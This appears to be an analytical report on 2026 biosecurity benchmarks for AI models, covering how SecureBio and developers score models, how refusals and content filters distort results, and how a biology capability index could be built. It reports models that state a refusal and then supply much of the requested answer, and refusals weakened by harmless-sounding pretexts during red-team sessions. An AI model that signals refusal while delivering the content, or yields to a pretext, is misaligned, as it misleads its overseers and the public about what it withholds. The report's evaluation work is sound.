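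The agents and experts in ABC-Bench also worked from different instructions. The experts had an earlier version with more hints about biology and method, which should have helped them. But the team rewrote the agents' instructions several times to get the best performance from them, and did not do the same for the experts. In Fragment Design, the agents submitted finished DNA pieces, while the experts submitted a program that had to produce suitable pieces from any sequence. An agent could check and repair its output before submitting, whereas one logic error in an expert's program might mean it produced nothing usable, which could explain some of the scores near zero. Liu and colleagues think feedback after the first task would have led some experts to spend less time on background research and more on checking.

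Familiarity with the software probably matters most. People who design DNA fragments professionally would normally use a dedicated design tool instead of writing a Python program. Every expert had at least two years of Python experience, but the team still found programming mistakes in several of their submissions. The team corrected simple errors, such as wrong indentation, before scoring the experts' work, but did not do the same for agents. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 sometimes submitted programs with indentation errors despite strong biological reasoning.

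ABLE provides some direct evidence that familiarity with the software affects experts' scores. Seven of its eleven experts had the preferred background, which included hands-on experience with protein design software. They averaged 94% on the design-model task, ahead of both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, while the other four averaged 72%. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction. If familiarity matters this much, the agents' large leads in ABC-Bench are good evidence that they write biology software better than most biologists can in an afternoon, but much weaker evidence that they are better at the biology.

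Both SecureBio benchmarks also barred their experts from using AI. Their results therefore show what people can do without it, but fewer scientists now work that way. *AppSci-Bench* let its human participants use a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them about four hours per task. The benchmark's own agent ran on the same model and scored below the better of two human attempts on most tasks.

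## SecureBio's dashboard and its Bio Capabilities Index, June 2026

In June 2026 SecureBio used Epoch's method to combine biology scores into the Bio Capabilities Index, one of the charts on its new "Trends in Biology" dashboard.

### SecureBio's case for the dashboard

SecureBio called the dashboard "the most complete display of biosecurity-relevant AI capabilities". It has more than a dozen metrics, and SecureBio updates it as new models and benchmarks appear. The aims are to track progress over time and notice when a test saturates. In 2025, Cai showed a version still in development that also included tests by other groups. Models had already nearly saturated many of the tests in that version.

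There is a strong case for running every model through one pipeline, because companies often report results on the same test in different ways. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. All three give results on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but the Gemini and o3 results come from an early variant with a slightly different set of questions. The Gemini report includes confidence intervals but no human baseline, while the other two include the baseline but no intervals. The three scores therefore aren't directly comparable, and readers can't tell how much of the gap between them is due to chance.

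SecureBio's first headline finding is that frontier models "have surpassed human-expert baselines". The evidence for this is strongest on the four static tests, where OpenAI's June 2026 model outscored every expert, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Agentic results are more mixed, since the best expert matched the best model on one ABC-Bench task.

Later results support the second finding, that capabilities continue to rise, though not on every test. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the VCT in April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It also did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and rare specialist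 knowledge. SecureBio described the changes as mixed and saw no distinct step up in biological capability.

The dashboard also tracks safeguards, which can change after a model's release, so each result applies to a system on a particular date. SecureBio first published results from BioTIER, its refusal test, for 52 models from ten developers, and has since begun to rerun the test regularly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes the early results of these reruns. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless and borderline prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while its refusals of hazardous prompts barely changed. SecureBio attributes the increase to the filters around the model.

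### The three unpublished tests

SecureBio publishes scores, but not questions, for three static tests: the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) and World Class Biology (WCB). It described them most fully in April 2026, when it tested GPT-5.5.

SecureBio modeled both the MBCT and the HPCT on the VCT. The MBCT covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory, such as getting bacteria to take up DNA or detecting a protein with a western blot. The HPCT covers practical work with a small number of human pathogens that a panel considered especially open to misuse, and its topics are much the same as the VCT's. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the HPCT's questions.

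WCB's questions cover experimental design, inference from one species to another and specialised biological mechanisms. In a note published with Donoughe's farewell post, SecureBio's executive director, Ben Mueller, described it as biology's counterpart to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He wrote that experts score under 15% because success often depends on insights that are unpublished or hard to find by searching. If so, a model that scores 68% must be working out many of the answers or piecing them together from scattered hints.

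| Test | Format | Experts | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 questions, two-thirds with images | 22% average | 52.0% | about 54% |
| MBCT | 200 questions, text only | 33% reference | 56.2% | about 60% |
| HPCT | text only | all below both models | 64.7% | no figure in SecureBio's summary |
| WCB | 96 questions, written answers | under 15% | 53.2% | about 68% |

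SecureBio gives margins with some of these scores, such as 53.2% ± 0.6% for GPT-5.5 on WCB, from at least ten runs. A margin that small can only reflect variation between runs on the same questions. The choice of questions adds much more uncertainty, since GPT-5.5's score would typically have moved by about 5 points if SecureBio's specialists had written a different 96 questions of the same kind. This uncertainty matters less when comparing two models on the same questions, because a hard question tends to be hard for both.

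The GPT-5.5 result also shows that it can be unclear which score should represent a model. SecureBio's June report puts GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points above GPT-5.5 on WCB, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, but the pre-release version SecureBio tested in April scored 53.2%. Different versions or settings may explain the gap. At about six points, it is twice the improvement SecureBio later reported on the VCT between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

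### What SecureBio has documented about the index

In its launch announcement, SecureBio specified the index's method and testing pipeline but gave no index values. Its posts on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra discuss the scores test by test. The table below lists the choices an analyst has to make to build such an index.

| Choice | SecureBio's announcement | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Same method as the ECI | How scores convert into capability |
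| Test conditions | One pipeline, identical configurations | Whether a gap reflects the models or their settings |
| Benchmarks in the index | No list | What "biology" means here |
| Anchors | None named | The zero point and the size of a unit |
| Intervals | No method given | Whether two models really differ |
| Refusals | No rule given for the index | The position of cautious models |
| Human experts | No mention | Whether the index can support a claim about experts |

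Anyone who quotes an index value needs this information, though a short launch post need not include all of it. For example, the finding that models have outperformed the experts comes from individual tests, and would apply to the index only if SecureBio had also placed the experts on it.

SecureBio does not state how the index treats refusals, which can greatly affect a model's score. Its posts on individual models often use refusal-corrected scores. If the index does too, Claude Opus 4's position on the HPCT would depend on less than a tenth of the questions. If the index counts refusals as errors, the model would appear to know almost nothing about the pathogens the test covers.

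Some of SecureBio's newer tests also need adjusting before they fit the formula. In ReproBAIT, an agent rebuilds a published biological AI tool from its paper, and the score is the percentage of the original tool's performance that the agent recovers. One variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task. The S-shaped curve never goes above 100%, so an index that includes this test has to cap or rescale the scores.

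### A dozen related tests instead of forty varied ones

Epoch's general index draws on 41 benchmarks by many authors, in subjects from mathematics to programming. SecureBio has about a dozen metrics, all related to biology, and wrote many of the tests itself. The formula works in both cases, but the results are not equally trustworthy.

A model's score on any test differs somewhat from what its ability would predict. If these errors are unrelated, they tend to cancel out as tests accumulate. Errors that tests share do not cancel. With $n$ tests and an average correlation of $\rho$ between the errors, the tests are only as informative as this number of unrelated ones:

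$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The real correlations are unknown. If $\rho$ is 0.1 for a varied collection, 41 tests carry about as much information as eight uncorrelated ones. If $\rho$ is 0.3 for a closely related collection, 12 tests carry less than three uncorrelated ones would. Doubling those 12 tests to 24 would raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ only from 2.8 to 3.0. SecureBio would gain more from one good test by an independent team than from several more of its own.

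Question format is a likely source of shared errors because the VCT, the MBCT and probably the HPCT all use the exact-match rule. If a new model knew no more virology than the last one but read lists of statements more carefully, it might judge 90% of the statements correctly instead of 87%. Its score on questions with six statements would then rise from 43% to 53%. A gain of about ten points on each test with this format would raise the index as if the model had improved broadly in biology.

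The fit can't reveal this problem because the formula can't distinguish capability from anything else that raises a model's scores on all the tests at once. The formula might predict the scores better than Epoch's does just because the tests resemble one another. WCB is a useful check because it requires written answers. The agentic suites are useful too, though their tasks share other difficulties, such as programming.

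An index can also count the same skill twice if it includes related tests. SecureBio now has VCT-v2, an updated version of the VCT that is harder to answer through shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra on each. SecureBio's summary doesn't give the size of the changes on the other tests, so suppose GPT-6.2 Astra gained 1 point on the HPCT and lost 2.5 points each on the MBCT and WCB. If all the tests have similar slopes and mid-range scores, the index will roughly follow the sum of the changes. That sum is +2 if the index includes both versions of the virology test, which puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but −1 if it includes only one, which puts it behind.

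SecureBio can run each new model on all its tests, so its table should have fewer missing scores than the one Ho and colleagues used. The remaining gaps are systematic. Cautious models refuse the most hazardous tests, companies withdraw old models before new tests exist, and models that can't read images can take only the text questions in the VCT. Refusals can remove much of a biosecurity index's evidence about a whole family of models, whereas a varied general index would still have many harmless tests on which to score them.

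The overlap that the scale depends on shrinks as tests saturate. For example, if GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 90% on the older public sets, almost all of its informative static scores come from SecureBio's own tests.

Removing saturated tests can also drop older models from the index. Suppose a 2023 model has useful scores on five old question sets and SecureBio retires two of them. With three left, the model would fall below a minimum of four, like Epoch's, and the chart would lose part of its history. Keeping the old tests avoids this, but the index then relies on questions that can't distinguish between current models. Ho and Berg found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated quickly, so a biology index faces this choice more often than a general one.

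SecureBio could reduce several of these difficulties by fitting the formula to individual questions, since it runs its own tests and has each model's answers. The questions' weight would then no longer depend on how many tests they are divided into, and the few hard questions in a saturated test could still distinguish between models. Ellison and colleagues applied item response theory to dual-use biology benchmarks and found difficult tasks that were still informative, which suggests the approach would be worthwhile.

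### Keeping the questions private

Leaked questions would especially harm an index with so few tests. Under its published rules for preventing leaks, SecureBio keeps some questions in a holdout set that no outside organisation sees, and regularly compares models' scores on those questions with their scores on the rest. It also adds canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that help reveal whether a document has leaked. Companies receive only overall scores, so they can't work on particular questions, and their contracts forbid them to train on the tests.

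The holdout comparison can catch serious leaks but probably not small ones. SecureBio doesn't give the size of its holdout sets. If it held back 50 of the MBCT's 200 questions, the gap between the two sets for a model with a true accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of 8 points, even without a leak. For a single model, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the gap reached about 16 points. Comparing models with one another makes the check more sensitive, because if the holdout questions are just harder, every model should do worse on them.

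Because the tests are private, outsiders have to rely on SecureBio to find errors in the answer keys and to judge how similar the tests are. SecureBio says that it never accepts funding that depends on the results and that developers cannot redact unfavourable findings. These rules are sensible, but they guard against bias more than against honest mistakes.

The index itself doesn't require this secrecy. A table of scores by model and test reveals nothing hazardous, and anyone could use it to repeat the fit, leave out one test at a time and see which models change rank. Epoch publishes the processed results behind its cybersecurity index.

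### Biology's pace and the general pace

Comparing a biology index with the general ECI is a hard way to tell whether AI is improving faster in biology than elsewhere, as Epoch's indices for single subjects show. The method described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values in the general index. It then re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one subject, such as mathematics, and rescales the results to the general index's two anchors.

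A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports the pattern in its title across most generations of Claude. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the Math ECIs of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general ECIs.

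However, these indices can't show whether a whole subject is advancing faster than AI in general. To see why, suppose a newer model is 20 points above an older one on the general scale, and both take a biology test and a programming test.

| | Biology test | Programming test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model's score | 38% | 12% |
| Newer model's score | 62% | 88% |
| Rise in log-odds | 1 | 4 |
| Slope from the general fit | 0.05 | 0.20 |
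| Gain on the subject's own scale | 20 | 20 |

The formula converts the log-odds of a score $p$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, into distance on the scale. Biology scores rose slowly as general capability increased, so the general fit gives the biology test a shallow slope. Dividing the small rise by that slope turns it back into 20 points. Raw scores also can't show whether biology is progressing slowly, because the shallow slope could instead mean that the biology questions vary widely in difficulty.

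If SecureBio fitted its index to biology scores alone, it estimated new difficulties and slopes but still had to choose the anchors. If it used Epoch's anchors, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, the index would show a 20-point gain between those models however much they actually differed in biology. If it used other anchors, its units would have no fixed relation to Epoch's. Either way, a ten-point rise on both indices would not mean that models had improved as much in biology as in other subjects. A separate biology index can still show whether progress within biology has sped up or slowed down, for example if the leading score rose twice as far in one year as in the year before.

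Comparing a model's biology ability with its general ability would require fitting both kinds of tests together. Epoch did this for cybersecurity by adding 34 benchmarks to the general index, which had almost none, and refitting everything. A similar fit with SecureBio's scores would show whether a company's models are weaker in biology than their general ability predicts, as they should be if the company has successfully filtered hazardous biology out of their training data.

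Such a comparison might also help explain why scores in different subjects rise together, which Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves open. There may be an underlying general ability, or companies may put separate work into every subject. If separate work is the reason, biology could fall behind as soon as companies stopped working on it, and a general index would be a poor substitute for a biology index.

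### Indices with weights set by hand

The simplest alternative to a fitted scale is to average the scores with weights that someone chooses. ARCK, a set of life-science leaderboards from IQuestLab, averages scores across three tracks: General, Co-Scientist (support for research work) and Bio-Designer (tasks with genomes, proteins and small molecules). Its conventional leaderboard weights the tracks equally, while its Life-Science Intelligence index gives General a weight of 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each.

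Weights like these can decide which model comes first. Here are two hypothetical models, scored out of 100 on each track.

| | General | Co-Scientist | Bio-Designer | Equal weights | Weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 50 | 50 | 63.3 | 58.0 |
| Model Y | 70 | 58 | 58 | 62.0 | 60.4 |

X is 20 points ahead on General and 8 points behind on each of the other two tracks. If General has weight $w$ and the other two share the rest equally, X leads when $20w > 8(1-w)$, or when $w$ is above about 0.29. X therefore leads when General's weight is one third and trails when it is 0.2, even though neither model's scores change.

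IQuestLab's real leaderboards differ in a similar way. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads the closed models on the conventional board with 66.2, against 64.8 for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 leads on the Life-Science Intelligence index. That index also applies thresholds that a model has to reach before it gets credit for a level of skill, so the weights may not be the cause of the difference. Claude models are missing from both boards because they refused too many prompts for IQuestLab to rank them. A fitted index could still have placed them using the tests they did take, though with less certainty.

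Hand-set weights have the advantage of being visible, so a drug developer who cares mostly about protein design can change the 0.4 weight and recalculate. A fitted index derives its weights from the data. In a least-squares fit with equal slopes, a test's influence on a model's value is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's expected score. Influence is therefore greatest at 50% and falls as the expected score approaches 100%. Suppose a new model's expected score is 95% on each of eight older tests and 55% on each of four newer ones. The four newer tests would have about 72% of the influence. If SecureBio had written all four, that model's index value would depend mostly on SecureBio's own recent tests, and readers could discover this only from the scores and slopes behind the fit.

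## Refusals, partial tests and test settings in 2026 scores

GPT-5.5 and Beam, Reflection's open-weight model, both scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2026, but on different sets of questions. GPT-5.5 took the full test, in which two-thirds of the questions include images, while Beam took 107 text-only questions from a later version. An index that used both scores without adjustment would wrongly treat the two models as equally capable in virology.

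### Two ways to count a refusal

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran its four static tests on the later version at a high reasoning setting, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off.

| Test | Score | Questions refused | Expert percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 52.0% | none | 100th |
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 56.2% | none | 100th |
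| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 64.7% | 0.1% | 100th |
| Rare specialist knowledge (WCB) | 53.2% | 4.9% | 100th, except for one expert who answered two questions |

GPT-5.5 refused so few questions that its scores hardly depend on how refusals are scored. Some earlier models are much harder to rank. On the pathogen test, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%, and both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

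Suppose a model answers 65 of 100 questions and gets 60% of those right, which is 39 correct answers. If refusals count as wrong, its score is 39%. If the tester drops them, its score is 60%. In general, for a model that refuses a share $r$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of the others right:

$$\text{refusals as wrong} = (1-r)\,a \qquad\qquad \text{refusals dropped} = a$$

Neither is the score we would see if the model had answered everything. That depends on $q$, its accuracy on the refused questions:

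$$\text{full score} = (1-r)\,a + r\,q$$

If the refused questions are no harder for the model than the rest, $q$ is also 60% and so is the full score. If $q$ is only 30%, the full score is 49.5%, so 60% is more than ten points too high as a measure of the model's knowledge. If $q$ is unknown, the full score could be anywhere from 39% to 74%. A model that refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets seven of the other ten right has a refusal-corrected score of 70%, but its full score could be anywhere from 7% to 97%.

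There are reasons to expect a low $q$. Models tend to refuse questions that are close to dangerous work, and these may be more specialised than the rest. A developer that trains a model to refuse a subject may also have removed that subject from the model's training text, which would make the model weakest on the questions it refuses.

Dropping refusals can also put two models in the wrong order. On a 100-question test, a permissive model might get 70% of the 65 less sensitive questions right and 55% of the other 35, for a total of about 65%. A cautious model might answer only the 65 less sensitive questions and get 67% of them right. The cautious model would appear to be two points ahead, but on the questions both models answered, it would be three points behind. Comparing models only on shared questions avoids this mistake, and SecureBio already compares models with experts this way.

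SecureBio's results on World Class Biology (WCB) show how much it can matter how refusals are scored. SecureBio gives refusal-corrected scores for three earlier OpenAI models, each of which refused about 16% of the questions. It does not make clear whether GPT-5.5's 53.2% counts refusals as wrong or leaves them out, so the table shows a range for that model.

| Model | Refusals dropped | Refusals as wrong |
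|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 63.2% | about 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.2% | about 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.2% | about 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% to 56% | 51% to 53% |

GPT-5.5 ranks fourth if refusals are left out, and first or second if they count as wrong. Even a few refusals can change the order when scores are close. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam refused 4.9% of WCB's questions. It scored 37.9% and ranked eighth of thirteen models. When Reflection's team left out refusals, it scored 39.8% and ranked sixth.

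### Refusals that still contain an answer

Both methods assume that a tester can tell whether a model refused, which is harder in agentic tests. On ABC-Bench's screening task, GPT-5.5 refused wholly or partly in 23% of runs, but SecureBio found that it typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway. On most tasks in ABLE, the protein design suite, it refused at a high rate. It often said it could not help, offered a safer alternative, and then provided much of what the task had asked for.

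GPT-5.5 made a refusal statement in every run of ABLE's planning task, so it has no refusal-corrected score for that task, although some of its plans met many of the criteria. ABLE's raw score gives such answers credit for the criteria they meet, but ABC-Bench, a suite by the same organisation, counts refusals as zero in its score across all runs.

I think it is a mistake for a biosecurity measure to discard runs in which a model declines and then gives a useful answer. These runs show both that the model can produce the information and that its refusal did not withhold it. Testers could preserve both findings by reporting the score on refused runs separately.

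### How refusals can bend an index

Suppose a company releases three models in a row that have the same knowledge of biology, and only the second refuses 35 of 100 questions. The table shows the scores they would get on a single test under each method. The first row assumes the models would get 60% of every kind of question right. The second row uses the permissive model's accuracy from above, which was 70% on the less sensitive questions and 55% on the rest.

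| How refusals count | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wrong, all questions equally hard | 60% | 39% | 60% |
| Dropped, refused questions harder | 65% | 70% | 65% |

If this test were on the Epoch Capabilities Index scale with a slope of 0.1, the first row would correspond to a fall of 8.5 points and an equal recovery. Those 8.5 points equal about seven months of progress at the pace Epoch measured for leading models in 2026. The second row would correspond to a rise of 2.4 points, followed by a fall. Neither row would reflect a change in the model's knowledge. In a full fit, other tests would dilute these effects unless the model refused questions on those too.

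Something like the first row may have happened. On the pathogen test, refusals fell from 35% for GPT-5.4 to 0.1% for GPT-5.5, but SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 without OpenAI's filter. If it tested GPT-5.4 with the filter on, counting refusals as wrong answers would make switching the filter off look like a jump in biological ability.

If companies tighten safeguards as their models improve, both ways of scoring refusals will distort the trend. Counting refusals as wrong will hide some of the improvement. Dropping them will base the index increasingly on harmless questions, which are not the ones a biosecurity organisation most wants to track.

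Fitting the index to individual questions would also help with refusals. The fit would treat a refused question as missing for that model and estimate its difficulty from the models that answered it. This would correct for refused questions being harder for everyone, but not for a model being unusually weak on the subjects it refuses, because there would be no answers to show that weakness. As a simpler precaution, SecureBio's charts fade the points for models that refused more than a quarter of a test and add a warning sign above 90%.

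### Filters on or off

Developers usually protect a deployed model in at least two ways. They train it to refuse some requests, and they run separate filters that can block a prompt or a reply. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with only the filters off, so the trained refusals remained. Scores without safeguards are better evidence of what a model can do, but scores from the deployed model better show what the public can obtain on the day of the test.

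A model's score can be much lower with safeguards than without them. An example from outside biology comes from xAI, which issued its later model cards under the name SpaceXAI. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0% on CyberGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, because the model refused every task. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives the same model 78.1%, after SpaceXAI switched to other developers' own results without safeguards where these were available. Opus 4.8 trails Grok 4.5 by about 80 points on the first card and by less than one point on the second.

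A developer's description of its own test settings can change from one report to the next. The Grok 4.5 card lists a score of 90.9% on WMDP's biology questions and says it was obtained with release safeguards on. The Grok 4.6 card repeats this score for Grok 4.5, but in a chapter where tests ran without production safeguards unless otherwise noted, and it notes no exception for WMDP. The discrepancy may not matter much here, since a model that refused many of the questions could not have scored 90.9%. On a more sensitive test, readers would need to know which description was right.

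Scores without filters are better for an index of capability, but SecureBio can't switch off a company's filters without the company's cooperation. Even with identical settings in SecureBio's own pipeline, a model tested through early access with filters off may score higher than an equally capable model that SecureBio can reach only through the public service. Open-weight models have a similar advantage because testers can run them without a provider's filter.

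### Why BioTIER is separate from capability

BioTIER measures how well a model's safeguards work. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 15 PhD-level specialists wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts and approved them by consensus over three rounds. A model should refuse 249 prompts for all users because they concern the most dangerous information. Another 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse, and a model should refuse them for the general public but may answer them for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some come close to the boundary, and a model should always answer them.

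The first two groups produce one score for refusing, and the third produces another for answering. Merging the two scores would be misleading, because a model that refused everything would be useless for biology but would still get 398 of the 542 prompts right, or 73.4%. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam refused 64.6% of the prompts it should refuse and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Its merged score would be slightly lower, at 73.3%.

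The procedure Reflection used counts even a wrong answer to a harmless question as a success, because the model did not refuse. If a capability index included BioTIER, a model's apparent biological ability would also rise whenever its developer improved a filter.

SecureBio found that models differed much more in how often they refused harmful prompts than in how often they answered harmless ones. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the prompts it should have refused, and the most cautious refused nearly all. Every model answered at least 75% of the harmless prompts, and many answered all of them. Cautious models made most of their mistakes on prompts near the boundary between harmful and harmless, which suggests that developers can strengthen safeguards without blocking ordinary biology.

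While SecureBio was finishing its BioTIER paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals on the dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% in three months because Google added refusals at the service level. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less than before, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A capability test run through the same services before and after such a change could give the same model different scores.

A good BioTIER score doesn't show that safeguards will withstand a persistent user, since each prompt is a single request. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio also had three specialists talk with the pre-release models for about 22 hours in total. The models usually withheld practical detail on dangerous subjects, but a harmless-sounding reason for the request sometimes weakened their refusals. SecureBio did not systematically test attempts to break the safeguards. It also drew no conclusion about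 how GPT-5.5's refusals would compare with GPT-5.4's in public use, because GPT-5.4's BioTIER result included the filters.

### Versions of the Virology Capabilities Test

OpenAI's report on o3 used an early variant of the VCT and asked for a single answer. It came out before SecureBio recommended asking for every correct statement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* reports that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% in the single-answer format. When SecureBio tested them in the recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format did not show this nine-point improvement, perhaps because both models were near its practical ceiling.

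Mixing formats also distorts the comparison with experts, who averaged 22.1% in the harder format. Dividing o3's 59% in the easier format by 22.1% suggests that it scores 2.7 times as high as the average virologist, but the ratio is 2.0 when both use the harder format.

xAI's cards add another difficulty, the choice of questions. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports scores on the text-only part of the VCT, which has 101 questions in the original version. Grok 4 scored 60% through the company's programming interface and 71% in its consumer app. The card compares these scores with the experts' 22.1% on the full test. It describes the VCT only as part of a set of knowledge tests and does not state the answer format, which made a difference of 15 points for o3 and 24 for o1.

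xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also used text-only questions. The latter gives Grok 4.1 61% and repeats the 60% for Grok 4. But in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4's score is 55%, with no explanation, and Grok 4.20's is 54%. Someone who took each new model's score from its own card would conclude that virology skill fell by seven points between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. The only comparison within a single card puts Grok 4.20 one point below Grok 4.

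A switch to the full VCT, which includes images, might explain Grok 4's five-point fall, because the model was poor at reading images and scored only 29% on LAB-Bench's figure questions. But Grok 4.20 scored 66% on those questions, so it should have scored well above Grok 4 on a VCT with images, and it did not. A new set of questions, other settings or chance could also explain the fall. Each figure needs checking in the developer's own table, because the same card's text puts Grok 4.20 below the human baseline on cloning questions, while its table gives the model 67% and the humans 60%.

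The table below brings the main published results together.

| Model | Tester | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | xAI | text-only | 60% or 71% |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | xAI | text-only | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | xAI | text-only | 61% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | xAI | not stated | 54% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | all 322 | 52.0% |
| Grok 4.5, 2026 | SpaceXAI | "multimodal", no number | 65.5% |
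| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | SpaceXAI | "multimodal", no number | 67.4% |
| Beam, November 2026 | *Beam Model Technical Report* | 107 text-only questions of VCT-v2 | 52% |

Grok 4.6's score is more than 15 points higher than GPT-5.5's and also higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which was about 61% in November. Grok 4.6 may be better than both, but the table isn't enough to establish that. SpaceXAI describes multimodal problems, which suggests that the test included images, but it doesn't give the number of questions or the answer format. Its card also reports 47.8% on a "Biosecurity VCT", an internal test that combines questions a model should answer with questions it should refuse. Despite the name, results on this test can't be compared with SecureBio's VCT results.

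Reflection's team is much clearer about what it tested. It used VCT-v2, the July 2026 release, but left out the 172 of its 279 questions that need images, and warned that its results do not apply to the whole test. Experts scored 21.1% on the same text-only questions, about 31 points below Beam, so comparing Beam with the experts is sounder than comparing it with GPT-5.5.

### Several scores from the same attempts

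Even with identical questions, testers have to decide which attempts count. Reflection's team gave Beam ten DNA sequences from ABC-Bench's Fragment Design task, three times each. Of the 30 attempts, 23 succeeded, four produced invalid designs, one was a refusal and two ran out of time. These results support four different scores:

| What counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 23 of 30 | 77% |
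| Attempts that finished | 23 of 28 | 82% |
| Finished attempts without refusals | 23 of 27 | 85% |
| Sequences solved at least once in three attempts | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The team's main figure is 82%. The 77% is more relevant to a user who needs a design on the first try, and the 100% to someone who can check several designs and keep the best. The team also required each design to pass every check, whereas SecureBio gave partial credit in its own results for this task, so none of these figures are comparable to the scores in the ABC-Bench paper.

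Scores also depend on the grader. For WCB's written answers, Reflection's team used a majority vote of three open-weight models, all among the thirteen it tested. Voting limits the effect of one model favouring its own answers, but a stricter or more lenient panel could still change every score. If SecureBio used a different grader, part of the 15-point gap between Beam and GPT-5.5 on WCB may come from the grading.

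Grok 4's scores in the consumer app and through the programming interface differ by 11 points, which is more than the improvement from o1 to o3. xAI does not explain the difference. Tools in the app might have helped, though with about 100 questions, some of the difference could be due to chance.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

Readers can allow for many of these differences if developers disclose them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard drawn up with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies, covers human baselines, the threat a test relates to, the questions and scoring, how testers drew out the model's ability, the results, and the conclusions. Under the standard, developers should report several details relevant here: the exact model version, the number of questions, the safeguards active during testing, any change from the benchmark's usual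 method, and the number of runs with a measure of uncertainty.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checks the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against this list. Usually two of the three researchers scored each test separately, then all three settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. The highest-scoring test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

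The companies could report their tests much better by copying one another. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria for at least one test. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's ability, and stating what result would have changed the conclusion. An example question should be easy to supply. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, recommends including one in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, with details such as the name of the virus removed.

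These reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and the researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. The 2026 documents vary in detail. Reflection's team states each test's release date, number of questions, scoring rule, number of runs and expert reference, but does not separate refusals from errors on three of the four static tests. SpaceXAI's entry for the VCT in the Grok 4.6 card gives two scores, the reasoning setting and a short description. It omits the expert baseline that xAI's cards included in 2025.

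*Evaluation Cards*, a project that monitors 101,843 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, also found systematic gaps in reporting well beyond biology. Some omissions in biology are for security reasons. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold a sensitive detail and still meet the criterion if it explains why and an independent party confirms that the testing met the standard.

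## Placing human experts on the same scale as models, 2026

An expert baseline is a score on one test, so it does not place experts on an index that combines many tests. One way to add them is to enter a group of people in the table of scores as if it were another model and estimate its capability with the same formula. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* did this in March 2026 with the framework behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the Lab published a more elaborate version in September. Both used mainly general, mathematical and scientific benchmarks, but most of their difficulties would also affect a biology index.

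### Human groups in the March fit

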